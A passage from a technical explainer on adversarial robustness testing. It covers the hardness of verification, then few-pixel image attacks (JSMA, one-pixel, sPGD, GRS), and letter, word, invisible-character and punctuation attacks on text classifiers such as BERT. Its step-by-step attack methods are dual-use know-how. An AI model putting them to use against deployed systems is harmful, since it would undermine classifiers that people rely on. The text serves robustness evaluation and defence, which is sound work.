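A tester may also want to count the allowed changes that flip the answer. Dividing that count by the total number of allowed changes gives the chance that one chosen at random will flip the answer. The count also helps compare two models that both have at least one flip. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, proved that counting the inputs that break a given requirement is #P-complete for neural networks. #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, and researchers generally believe that its hardest problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Barceló and colleagues found that counting is #P-complete even for a linear model, although finding the smallest flip in such a model takes little more than a sort.

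Marzari and colleagues' exact method uses a verification tool to check whether a region of inputs contains a violation, and then whether it contains an input that causes no violation. If it contains both, the method cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each half. On small networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, this took between three and four hours. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

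The approximate method took about two hours on the five-input networks. For one of them, it estimated the share of violating inputs at between 8.4 and 13.2 per cent, with at least 99 per cent confidence. An estimate is therefore often enough for a tester who needs only a rate, but an estimate close to zero does not prove that no flip exists.

### What worst-case hardness implies

If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no verification method can be correct, always reach a definite answer and be fast on every ReLU network. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the resulting choice between complete verifiers, which always determine whether a network is safe but may need a search that grows exponentially, and incomplete verifiers, which run quickly but sometimes fail to prove that a safe network is safe.

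Some networks can still be checked despite this result. The networks in the proofs encode puzzles, which nobody trains networks to do. Katz and colleagues checked a prototype system for avoiding aircraft collisions, with five input features and 300 ReLUs. Searching every combination of ReLU states could involve 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, but their program could ignore many of the ReLUs. For one input, it proved in six seconds that no change of up to 0.01 in each feature would alter the advice. The proof for changes of up to 0.1 took about four hours. They managed to check all inputs at once only for small networks.

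Hardness does not protect a system from attack either. It rules out a fast method that finds a flip in every network that has one, but an attacker only needs a method that works on the network at hand. Marro and Lombardi compared a set of seven approximate attacks with an exact solver on small image networks of about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. For handwritten digits, the attacks on fast settings found flips that were on average 4.65 per cent further from the original image than the nearest flip. For small colour photographs, the average was 2.04 per cent. These attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer, while the exact solver and a slower version of the attacks together took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster. The comparison leaves out the 12 to 16 per cent of cases in which the solver could not establish the nearest flip, so it may somewhat overstate how well the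 attacks did.

### Attackers need one flip, defenders must rule out all

The defender has to rule out every change in the set, because the attacker needs only one that flips the answer and can confirm it with a single query. Testing a billion of the 1.3 × 10¹² five-mark texts without finding a flip covers less than 0.1 per cent of them.

An attacker who can see the scores can also avoid going through the set in order, for example by using the greedy search that Wang and colleagues describe. The attacker tries all 630 single insertions, keeps the one that lowers the margin most, and then tries every way of adding a second mark to that text. Reaching five marks this way takes 30 × (21 + 22 + 23 + 24 + 25) = 3,450 queries, or 3.5 seconds, compared with 41 years for the full set. The search can miss a flip that depends on two marks that have no effect separately. This is a minor drawback for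 an attacker, but a defender cannot treat a failed greedy search as proof that no flip exists.

Marro and Lombardi point out that an attack needs only one change that flips the answer, while robust training needs weights that keep the answer the same under every allowed change. They prove that finding such weights, even for a single input, belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe is strictly harder than NP. They argue that this helps explain why attackers have repeatedly broken published defences, though their proof covers only the worst case.

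An attacker can study the finished system by querying it and can concentrate on one input, while the defender has to protect many inputs and keep the system accurate on ordinary ones. Battista Biggio, who co-wrote *Wild Patterns*, told the computing magazine Communications of the ACM that images are especially hard to defend because the space of pixels is so large that an attacker can do almost anything. Malicious software gives an attacker less freedom, he said, because its instructions and bytes have specific meanings.

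The imbalance can reverse if the system checks each input as it arrives. Marro and Lombardi propose Counter-Attack, which attacks every incoming input and flags it if a small change flips the answer. If an attacker has flipped the answer with a small change, undoing that change flips it back, so an exact search from the altered input will find a flip. Fooling this check with a larger change is, in the worst case, harder than running it. The method requires a slow search for every input and, if the model is fragile, flags many harmless ones.

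### Why blocklists fail

A blocklist stores inputs that are known to cause flips and rejects them when they appear again, but it can cover only a small share of the inputs that would cause flips. If only one in 10,000 of the five-mark versions of a 20-token sentence flipped the answer, about 129 million versions would still do so. A list of a million of these would cover less than 1 per cent of them, and no versions of any other sentence.

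An attacker can also avoid the list by slightly changing a blocked input. The altered input (0.5, 0.6, 0.2) from the first section scores −0.1, so the three-feature classifier answers "no". If the defender blocks that input, the attacker can use (0.5, 0.6, 0.19), which is not on the list. It scores −0.105, so the answer is still "no". Inputs that flip the answer tend to have neighbours that also flip it, because a score clearly below zero usually stays below zero after another tiny change.

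Blocking a pattern, such as every text with two adjacent punctuation marks, catches more inputs than blocking them one at a time, but it also rejects legitimate text, such as sentences that end with a quotation mark after a full stop. The defender also has to guess in advance what bad inputs have in common, and Marro and Lombardi cite a case in which that failed. Several detectors looked for properties that their designers expected adversarial examples to have, and Carlini and Wagner then generated adversarial examples without those properties.

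## Finding the few pixels that flip an image classifier

Testing every two-pixel change to one small greyscale image would take 231 days at 1,000 queries a second, so testers use searches that try only some of the changes. For each test image, the tester searches for a change of at most k pixels that flips the model's decision. The tester then reports the robust accuracy, which is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and the search fails to flip. This is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger search may find flips that this one missed.

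### Saliency maps

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) tested the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) on handwritten digits. JSMA was one of the first methods for changing only some of an image's pixels. It is a white-box method, though it does not need the network's training data. The tester picks a wrong answer, called the target, and tries to make the network give it.

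The Jacobian is a table of gradients with a row for each answer and a column for each pixel. JSMA uses the table to give every pixel a saliency value. The value is zero if brightening the pixel would lower the target's score or raise the combined score of the other answers. Otherwise, it is the rate at which the target's score would rise multiplied by the rate at which the others' combined score would fall.

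| Pixel | Effect on the target's score | Effect on the other scores combined | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | −0.4 | 0.20 |
| B | +0.9 | +0.3 | 0 |
| C | +0.3 | −0.9 | 0.27 |

In this invented example, pixel B raises the target class's score most, but it also raises the other classes' scores, so the method picks pixel C. It then brightens the chosen pixels, recomputes the Jacobian for the new image, and repeats until the network gives the target answer or the change reaches a set limit.

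Papernot and colleagues tested their method on LeNet, an early digit-recognition network, using the MNIST digits. It produced the chosen wrong answer in 97.10 per cent of attempts and changed 4.02 per cent of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. Each altered image took less than a second to make. In the examples they print, the method changed between 0.26 and 13.78 per cent of the pixels, or 2 to 108 pixels.

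### The one-pixel attack

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) point out in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* that changing 4 per cent of an image can be obvious to people. They limited the change to a single pixel and searched for it using only the probabilities that the network gives to its answers. Because the search doesn't need gradients, it also works on networks whose gradients are unavailable.

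The search codes each candidate change as five numbers: the pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its red, green and blue values. It starts with 400 random candidates and improves them by differential evolution, a method that combines existing candidates into new ones. For each candidate in the population, the program picks three others, a, b and c, and computes

child = a + 0.5 × (b − c).

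Suppose a is (10, 12, 200, 40, 30), b is (14, 20, 250, 100, 90) and c is (8, 16, 150, 120, 10). Half the difference between b and c is (3, 2, 50, −10, 40). Adding this to a gives the child (13, 14, 250, 30, 70), a strong red pixel three columns and two rows away from a. The program applies this change to the original image and runs the network on the result. The child replaces the candidate it is compared with if it gives the target answer a higher probability.

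Each child competes with only one candidate, which keeps the population varied and makes the search less likely to settle early on one part of the image. The differences between candidates set the size of the steps, so the steps shrink as the candidates become more alike. The search runs for at most 100 rounds, or about 40,000 network evaluations, while a 32-by-32 colour image has 17 billion one-pixel versions.

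Su and colleagues tested three networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog and ship. They also tested AlexNet on photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, after resizing the photographs to 227 by 227 pixels.

| Images | Network | Sample | Images that one pixel flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | All-convolutional network | 500 | 68.71% |
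| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | Network in Network | 500 | 71.66% |
| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | VGG16 | 500 | 63.53% |
| CIFAR-10, original test set | All-convolutional network | 500 | 22.60% |
| CIFAR-10, original test set | Network in Network | 500 | 35.20% |
| CIFAR-10, original test set | VGG16 | 500 | 31.40% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 105 | 16.04% |

The paper's best-known result, that one pixel can flip 67.97 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images, is the average of the first three rows. Those images came from a version of the test set on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, which includes rotated, clipped and blurred pictures and some with random bad pixels. The sample also included pictures that the networks already got wrong. When Su and colleagues used only pictures from the original test set that the networks got right, the average fell to 29.7 per cent. The lower figure better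 measures how often one pixel turns a right answer into a wrong one.

The ImageNet figure represents about 17 flipped photographs out of 105, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 10 and 24 per cent. AlexNet's accuracy on unaltered images was only 57.3 per cent. The search used the same number of evaluations as on CIFAR-10, although the images had 50 times as many pixels, so a longer search might have flipped more of them.

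Earlier versions of the paper give different figures, which still circulate. In the first preprint, from October 2017, Su and colleagues reported that changing one pixel flipped 73.8 per cent of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a single network. In February 2018, they reported 68.36 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 41.22 per cent for 600 ImageNet photographs. For the final version, they drew a new ImageNet sample, first converted the photographs from JPEG to a lossless format, and reported a rate of 16.04 per cent. A rate quoted from this paper is therefore ambiguous without the version and the images used.

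The networks confused some classes more easily than others. Changing one pixel could often make a network classify a cat as a dog, but seldom as a car. For most pairs of classes, the attack worked about equally well in both directions, though ships were misclassified as aeroplanes much more often than aeroplanes as ships. Among the Kaggle images, one picture of a dog could be misclassified as any of the other nine classes with a suitable one-pixel change.

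Su and colleagues also compared differential evolution with random search. Random search flipped the all-convolutional network's decision on 49.70 per cent of the Kaggle images but VGG16's on only 15.57 per cent, so differential evolution helped much more on VGG16. How much better it is than random search is uncertain, because the paper describes the random search as 100 tries per image in one sentence and lists 80,000 evaluations for both methods in another.

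The length of the search also matters in later tests. The one-pixel attack in Torchattacks, a public library of attacks, runs by default for 10 steps with a population of 10, while the paper used up to 100 steps and a population of 400. A tester who keeps the defaults runs a much weaker search, so the model will probably look more robust than it would under the paper's settings.

A single changed pixel can be visible. The average change in the attacked pixel was between 123 and 158 levels per colour channel on a scale from 0 to 255. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) note in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* that methods which limit only the number of changed pixels often produce visible changes. Their white-box method penalises both the number of changed pixels and the strength of the change.

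Gradient descent can't directly minimize the number of changed pixels, because each pixel's contribution to the count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as it changes. Heshmati and colleagues replace the count with a smooth formula, in which a change of size x adds 1 − exp(−x²/2σ²). With σ set to 0.1, a change of 0.5 adds almost exactly 1 and a change of 0.01 adds about 0.005. They report success on every image from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The method looks for a small change but doesn't limit the number of pixels, so this result doesn't show what share of images can be flipped by changing five pixels.

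### Sparse gradient search and random search

For changes that alter every pixel slightly, the usual white-box test is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeatedly moves the image a short way in the direction the gradient indicates, bringing it back within the allowed amount of change if it has gone too far. Limiting the number of changed pixels makes this harder, because the search can't move gradually from one choice of pixels to another. If one change alters a pixel in the top left corner and another alters one in the bottom right, their average alters both and breaks a one-pixel limit.

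Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, get around this by searching for positions and colours separately. Their method, sPGD, keeps a colour change for every pixel and a mask of ones and zeros that determines which changes take effect. It updates the colour changes in fixed steps in the direction of the gradient's sign. To choose the mask, it gives each pixel a continuous score, updates the scores with the gradient, and sets the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores.

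A small change in the scores usually leaves the same k pixels ranked highest, so the search can get stuck. If the mask stays the same for three steps in a row and the answer has not flipped, the program draws new random scores. Zhong and Liu run two versions of the search. The projected version changes only the colours of the k selected pixels at each step, which refines the current choice. The unprojected version also updates the colours of pixels outside the mask, so those pixels start from better colours if the mask later selects them.

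The other common test, sparse random search (Sparse-RS), uses no gradients. It starts with k random pixels. At each step, it replaces some of them with other random pixels and sets each colour channel of the new ones to 0 or 1 at random. The search keeps the change only if it brings the image closer to a flip. It replaces many pixels at a time early on and fewer later.

Sparse-AutoAttack (sAA) combines both versions of sPGD with Sparse-RS, and counts an image as flipped if any of the three succeeds. A complete run can take a lot of computation. If a forward pass, in which the network computes its scores, takes 1 unit, the backward pass that computes the gradient takes about 2. Each step of sPGD therefore takes about 3 units and each step of Sparse-RS takes 1, so the three searches together take up to about 7 units per step. Images that one search has already flipped don't need the others.

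### Gradient-guided Random Search

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) examines whether a single search could replace these three. It describes every few-pixel attack as a rule for proposing changes and a rule for accepting them. sPGD uses the gradient to propose changes and accepts every one. Sparse-RS proposes changes at random and accepts only improvements. The paper's method, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), uses the gradient to propose changes but accepts only improvements.

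Each proposal is checked because a gradient is accurate only for small changes, and a pixel in these attacks may go from black to white. For an image with C colour channels, the paper proves that the true change in the margin differs from the gradient's prediction by at most λC/2, where λ is a bound on how fast the gradient varies as the pixel changes colour. The prediction is exact for a linear classifier, where λ is 0, but deep networks can have a large λ, in which case the prediction may be badly wrong.

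With a budget of 20 pixels, GRS works as follows:

1. It picks 20 pixels at random, gives them random colours, and computes the margin and its gradient.
2. It gives every pixel outside the set an "add score", the fall in the margin that the gradient predicts if that pixel takes its best extreme colour.
3. It gives every pixel in the set a "drop score", the amount by which the gradient indicates that pixel is currently lowering the margin.
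4. It draws some pixels to add, favouring high add scores, and the same number to drop, favouring low drop scores. It swaps 16 pixels at first and only one or two by the end.
5. It sets the colour of each new pixel from the signs of the gradient.
6. It runs the network on the new image. If the margin is lower, it keeps the swap. If not, it returns to the previous set. It stops when the margin falls below zero.
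7. After a rejected swap, it avoids the pixels it has just tried until it accepts another swap or runs short of untried pixels.

As an example of step 5, suppose a pixel has the colour (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) and the margin's gradient for its three channels is (−0.3, 0.4, 0.1). Raising red lowers the margin, so red becomes 1. Lowering green and blue also lowers it, so both become 0. The predicted fall in the margin is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.57, which is also the pixel's add score.

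The signs are more reliable than the scores. With three channels there are eight extreme colours, so a random guess would pick the best one 12.5 per cent of the time. The signs gave the best colour in 26 to 36 per cent of cases on nine CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist small changes, and in 15 to 23 per cent on five ImageNet models.

Add scores can be misleading. On two ImageNet models, the top 0.1 per cent of pixels by add score should have lowered the margin by 0.07 to 0.08, but adding them raised it by 0.02 to 0.05 on average. GRS therefore follows the scores only loosely, drawing pixels at random with weight exp(z/T), where z is how many standard deviations a pixel's add score is above the average. A higher temperature T makes the draw follow the scores less closely.

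GRS uses a temperature of 4 for adding pixels, which gives a pixel whose score is four standard deviations above average 2.7 times the weight of an average one. It uses a temperature of 1 for dropping pixels because the drop scores were more accurate on these ImageNet models. At that temperature, a pixel that far above average has 55 times the weight of an average one.

### Results on 18 settings

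*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares GRS with sAA on 18 combinations of model and budget, 13 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet. The budget is 5, 10 or 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, and 50 of the 50,176 pixels in an ImageNet image. Each search ran for 10,000 steps. The table gives robust accuracy for seven of the settings, where a lower number means a stronger test.

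| Model | Pixels | Projected sPGD | Unprojected sPGD | Sparse-RS | sAA | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5 | 8.7% | 18.6% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for L∞ changes (Gowal) | 20 | 9.4% | 15.7% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for L2 changes (Sehwag) | 20 | 6.3% | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sPGD (sAT) | 20 | 75.4% | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
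| CIFAR-10, trained against sPGD (sTRADES) | 20 | 84.0% | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 50 | 3.7% | 21.9% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, trained for L∞ changes (XCiT) | 50 | 30.5% | 33.3% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

GRS was stronger than sAA, or within one percentage point of it, on 17 of the 18 settings. To decide whether a difference could be due to chance, the paper counted only the images that one test flipped and the other did not. On the Gowal model, GRS alone flipped 49 images and sAA alone flipped 15. By this comparison, GRS was significantly stronger on 8 settings, sAA on one (the Sehwag model), and neither on the remaining 9.

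GRS uses 3 units of computation per step, while sAA uses up to 7. On one graphics processor, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The three members of sAA took 527 to 699 seconds when each ran on every image, although an actual sAA run skips images that an earlier member has flipped.

In these results, ordinary training also gave little protection against a good search for pixels to change. Changing five of an image's 1,024 pixels reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to about 6 per cent, and changing ten reduced it to 0.1 per cent. On ImageNet, changing 50 pixels, a thousandth of the image, reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to about 3 per cent.

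GRS needs gradients, so a tester who sees only a model's scores cannot use it in place of Sparse-RS. Three of its settings were tuned on two of the five ImageNet models, using images that were not in the evaluation, but the gains on the other three models were similar. On CIFAR-10, the final version ran with only one random starting point per model. Combining sAA and GRS lowered robust accuracy further in most of the test conditions, so each misses some flips that the other finds.

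### Why the search should reject bad steps

Most of GRS's strength comes from its rule for rejecting swaps. When GRS accepted every swap instead, it missed many more flips, and robust accuracy rose from 6.0 to 17.5 per cent on the ordinary CIFAR-10 model and from 58.0 to 87.2 per cent on the sTRADES model.

A simplified calculation in the paper explains the size of this effect. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels and the budget is 20. Fifty of the pixels are helpful, each lowers the margin by the same amount, and the answer flips once the set contains 10 of them. The gradient gives no information about which pixels are helpful.

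A simple search swaps one random pixel at a time in a set of 20 and keeps only improvements. If the set has no helpful pixels yet, a swap succeeds when the new pixel is one of the 50 helpful ones among the 1,004 outside the set, which happens about once in 20 tries. Once the set has nine helpful pixels, a swap must replace one of the 11 unhelpful pixels with one of the 41 remaining helpful ones. The chance of that is 11/20 × 41/1,004, or about one in 45. On average, the search takes about 300 steps to collect ten helpful pixels.

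A blind search that accepts every step loses helpful pixels as easily as it gains them, so it must have ten in the set at the same moment by luck. The chance at any step is at most

C(20,10) × (50/1,024)¹⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸,

or one success in about 7 × 10⁷ steps. Both searches are equally ignorant of where the helpful pixels are. The first is faster because it keeps its partial progress.

In real networks, helpful pixels differ in strength, but the assumption that their effects add up is reasonable near the states the search visits. The paper compared the effect of a swap with the sum of the effects of adding one pixel and dropping the other, and found correlations of 0.95 to 1.00 on every model.

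### How a test can mislead

The two models trained against sPGD learned from images it had altered, a form of adversarial training covered in a later section. When tested with sPGD, they still classified 75 to 84 per cent of the images correctly. When tested with Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients, they classified only 35 to 61 per cent correctly. A developer who trained the sTRADES model and then tested it with projected sPGD alone would report a robust accuracy of 84.0 per cent. With the same model, images and budget, GRS reduced that accuracy to 58.0 per cent, and GRS and sAA together reduced it to 56.3 per cent.

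This is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients no longer point to its weak spots, so gradient-based tests miss them. On both models, pixels with higher add scores tended to lower the margin less when the program added them. Even the strongest tests left far more images correctly classified than on the other CIFAR-10 models. The training therefore made the models somewhat harder to flip, but it also made sPGD a poor way to measure the improvement.

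On other models, testing with random search alone misses flips that a gradient-based attack finds. On the ImageNet XCiT model, random search (Sparse-RS) left 40.3 per cent of images correctly classified, while the gradient-based attack (projected sPGD) left 30.5 per cent. The gradient helped sPGD find flips that random search was too slow to find within 10,000 steps.

A weak attack can make even a model with no special training look more robust than it is. With a budget of five pixels, the ordinary CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 6.0 per cent under GRS and 61.1 per cent under GreedyPixel, another recent attack. GreedyPixel sets pixels one at a time in an order that it computes from the original image and never revises. A claim that a model withstands five-pixel changes is therefore hard to judge without the name of the attack and the number of steps. Tests that use a gradient-based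 attack should also use one that works without gradients.

The tester should also check each flip. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran each successful image through the network again to confirm that the answer was wrong, and checked that no more than k pixels differed and that every colour value was within the legal range. Without the last two checks, a program could break those limits and make the model look weaker than it is.

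### From image files to cameras

All these tests change pixel values directly in the image that the network receives. A tester who marks a real object and films it has much less control. If a road sign 75 centimetres wide spans 32 pixels, each pixel covers a square about 2.3 centimetres wide. A coloured dot of that size would line up with a single pixel only by luck, and it would move across the pixel grid as the car carrying the camera approached. Lighting, focus and image compression would also change its colour in the image. A one-pixel flip in an image file is therefore weak evidence that a mark on the real object would flip the classifier's decision.

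Larger marks survive these changes better. Zhong and Liu mention stickers on road signs and broken pixels in LED screens as physical counterparts of few-pixel changes, and extend sPGD to alter groups of neighbouring pixels in a chosen pattern. In the best-known road-sign test, reported in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames from a moving car. The stickers covered much more than a few pixels, and the classifier was a research model the team had trained themselves.

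Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested such attacks on commercial systems. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of one system, but most did not work on others, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so an attack meant to hide a sign has to work in nearly every frame. The same memory can help an attack that makes the system detect a sign that isn't there, since a brief error may persist. The share of misread frames, such as the 84.8 per cent for the stop sign, therefore doesn't show how often a complete driving system would fail.

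## Finding the letter, word or punctuation mark that flips a text classifier

A text classifier sorts text into categories, such as news topics or positive and negative reviews. Testers search for edits that change its decision, much as they do with images, under a limit such as one letter or one comma.

### Replacing one letter

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to estimate the effect of every possible letter replacement at once. The white-box method works on classifiers that process text one character at a time. For each position in the text, such a classifier receives a list of numbers with one entry for every character in its alphabet. The entry for the character at that position is 1, and the others are 0.

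The loss, J, rises as the classifier moves away from the right answer. Let g(i, c) be the rate at which the loss rises as the entry for character c at position i rises. Replacing a with b at position i lowers the entry for a from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for b from 0 to 1. Multiplying each change by its rate and adding the results gives

change in J ≈ g(i, b) − g(i, a).

Suppose position 40 holds a "d", and the rates there are 0.3 for "d", 1.4 for "P" and 0.1 for "t". Replacing "d" with "P" should raise the loss by about 1.1, while replacing it with "t" should lower it by about 0.2, so the search tries "P". One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the rates for every character at every position. For a 100-character text and a 95-character alphabet, that is enough to estimate the effect of all 9,400 possible single-character replacements, which would otherwise each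 need a separate run.

One published example is a news report on the South African township of Soweto, which was marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism". The classifier labelled the report World with a probability of 57 per cent. After the search changed "mood" to "mooP", the label became Science/Technology, with a probability of 95 per cent. In a report on British politics, changing "opposition" to "oBposition" changed the label from World (75 per cent) to Business (94 per cent).

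As with pixels, the gradient gives only an estimate, so Ebrahimi and colleagues recomputed it after every edit. They also kept the ten most promising versions of the text at each step (beam search) so that one bad estimate would not spoil the search. For an insertion or deletion, the estimate adds up the differences for all the characters that shift within the word.

The search could change up to 10 per cent of the characters in a news report. It flipped the classifier's decision on more than 90 per cent of the reports, even when only wrong answers with a probability of at least 90 per cent counted. With a threshold of 50 per cent, it changed an average of 4.18 per cent of the characters, or about eight in a 200-character report. One-letter flips like "mooP" are therefore not typical.

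The search could make a replacement only if the resulting word was not already in the classifier's vocabulary, which prevented edits such as "now" to "not". Crowd workers also labelled 600 reports by topic, half of them altered. Their median accuracy was 87.5 per cent on the originals and 85.7 per cent on the altered reports, so the edits seldom changed the topic for a human reader.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also found that after one edit, the network's representation of a word often moved closer to those of unrelated words with similar spelling. For "loral", a misspelling of "local", the nearest words included "moral" and "coral". For "pas!t", they included "pasture" and "pastor".

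*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) describes a later search called Charmer, which first picks a few promising positions. It then tries every replacement character at those positions and keeps the version with the highest loss. This takes more model runs than the gradient estimate but measures the loss directly.

### Changing one word

Replacing a whole word is more likely to change the right answer. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* cites a 2023 finding that 56.5 per cent of one method's attacks altered the meaning of the sentence. Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried their method on words, using a classifier of film reviews. They allowed a replacement only if the new word had a similar meaning and the same part of speech. Changing one or two words flipped the classifier's decision on only 41 reviews, 2 per cent of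 those it had got right. Some of these flips came from replacing a positive word with a stronger one, such as "good" with "terrific", in a review that was negative overall.

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues report much higher rates in *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024). They first examined the output of three existing attacks on BERT, a 2018 language model that developers often train further as a classifier. The attacks could change several words but often succeeded after changing only one.

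| Attack | News reports flipped | Share of these flips with one word changed | Film reviews flipped | Share of these flips with one word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 17.0% | 72.4% | 49.2% |
| BAE | 19.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 66.6% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% | 66.2% |

CLARE flipped the classifier's decision on 90 per cent of the film reviews that it had classified correctly. About 66 per cent of the successful attacks changed one word, so one-word edits flipped the decision on about 60 per cent of the correctly classified reviews. The same words worked in many texts. Inserting "online", for example, repeatedly made the classifier label business news as technology.

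Xu and colleagues defined a word's flip capability as the share of texts whose classification it can flip by replacing one of their words. They defined a classifier's robustness to single words as the share of all text-word pairs in which no such replacement causes a flip. For example, if a vocabulary has three words that can flip two, one and none of four reviews, their flip capabilities are 50, 25 and 0 per cent. Three of the 12 pairs contain a flip, so the robustness is 75 per cent, which equals 100 per cent minus the average flip capability.

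Measuring these values exactly took 197 hours on one graphics processor for the news classifier and 115 hours for film reviews. Ninety-five per cent of the words in BERT's vocabulary could each flip at least 6.5 per cent of the news reports and 12.4 per cent of the reviews. The strongest 0.1 per cent, about 30 words, could flip up to 38.7 per cent of the news reports and 49.4 per cent of the reviews. These figures include correct flips as well as faults, because the measurement ignores meaning. If "awful" replaces "superb" in a review, the classifier ought to change its answer, but this still counts towards the flip capability of "awful".

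Their attack, SP-Attack, tries the 50 words with the highest flip capability at every position. From the changes that flip the decision, it selects one that leaves the text fluent and close in meaning to the original, according to an automatic similarity score. Changing one word this way flipped BERT's decision on 82.7 per cent of the news reports and 93.5 per cent of the film reviews it had classified correctly.

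Human annotators judged that 87 per cent of the altered news reports and 93 per cent of the altered reviews still fitted their original label. If those samples are typical, about 72 per cent of the news reports and 87 per cent of the reviews can be misclassified after a one-word change. TextFooler did worse, with only 69 per cent of its altered film reviews still fitting their original label.

Different rules for allowed words probably explain much of the gap between the 2 per cent for *HotFlip* and the 93.5 per cent for SP-Attack, although the figures also come from different classifiers and different film reviews. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to resemble the one it replaced, whereas Xu and colleagues compared whole sentences, in which one unrelated word may make little difference to the similarity score.

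### Characters that readers cannot see

Some edits leave the text looking the same on the screen, so the right answer can't have changed for a reader. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) tested invisible characters, lookalike letters, and control codes that reorder or delete characters when a program displays the text. They had access only to the systems' outputs, not to the models' internals. Their targets included machine translation, where the edits make the translation worse instead of changing a label.

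A single edit of this kind significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable models, and three edits made most of the models practically useless. The edits worked against commercial systems from Microsoft and Google and against open models from Facebook, IBM and Hugging Face. They avoid the main difficulty with one-word edits, which is judging whether a synonym is close enough. Testers have to compare the underlying character codes, because checking a text by eye is not enough.

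### One punctuation mark

In *Punctuation-level Attack*, the 2023 paper whose counts of possible edits appeared earlier, Wang and colleagues left every word intact and changed one punctuation mark. They tested four operations: inserting a mark, moving one to another position (which they call displacement), deleting one, and replacing one with another. They applied these to three tasks:

- CoLA asks whether a sentence is linguistically acceptable.
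- QQP asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same.
- WANLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

For each item, they tried every possible edit of each type and counted the item if at least one edit changed the model's answer. The last column gives the result for insertions when the attacker makes only one attempt per item.

| Task and model | Insert | Move | Delete | Replace | Insert, one attempt |
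|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, ELECTRA | 90.8% | 80.4% | 5.9% | 74.6% | 67.4% |
| CoLA, XLM-R | 93.7% | 80.7% | 5.9% | 20.2% | 28.8% |
| QQP, DistilBERT (first version) | 47.2% | 26.8% | 6.0% | 19.7% | 14.7% |
| QQP, DistilBERT (second version) | 48.2% | 23.4% | 7.0% | 29.7% | 8.7% |
| WANLI, RoBERTa | 66.7% | 26.1% | 6.2% | 45.8% | 8.4% |
| WANLI, DeBERTa | 80.1% | 38.4% | 9.0% | 54.8% | 15.3% |

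Wang and colleagues describe the 90.8 and 93.7 per cent for CoLA as "single-shot" results in the text of their paper, but their table shows that these figures come from the exhaustive search and that one attempt flipped 67.4 and 28.8 per cent. Specifying the search when quoting a figure avoids this confusion.

Insertion flipped the most items partly because it gave the search the most options to try. On average, a CoLA sentence allowed 363 insertions, 41 replacements, 12 moves and one deletion, while a WANLI pair allowed 1,161 insertions. The number of replacements per mark in the text implies that the search used about 36 kinds of mark. These included marks that English writers rarely type, such as the wide comma used in Chinese.

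A sentence counts as flipped if at least one of its 363 insertions changes the classifier's decision, so one accidental comma would flip a sentence far less often than the table suggests.

To choose a single insertion without trying it first, the attacker trains a copy of the target classifier on the labels the target gives to a set of texts. The attacker then trains a second model to predict whether inserting a given mark at a given position will flip the label. For a new sentence, this second model ranks all the insertions, and the attacker submits the highest-ranked one.

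Wang and colleagues call this a zero-query method, but only the final search needs no queries, because training the copy requires the target's answers. The guess also becomes less accurate as the number of options grows. It flipped 74 per cent as many sentences as the exhaustive search with ELECTRA on CoLA, but only 13 per cent with RoBERTa on WANLI. Submitting the five highest-ranked insertions raised the flip rate for RoBERTa from 8.4 to 26.2 per cent.

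A tester with free access to the model can try all the insertions instead of guessing. At 1,000 queries a second, this takes about 0.4 seconds for a CoLA sentence and 1.2 seconds for a WANLI pair.

### When the new answer is right

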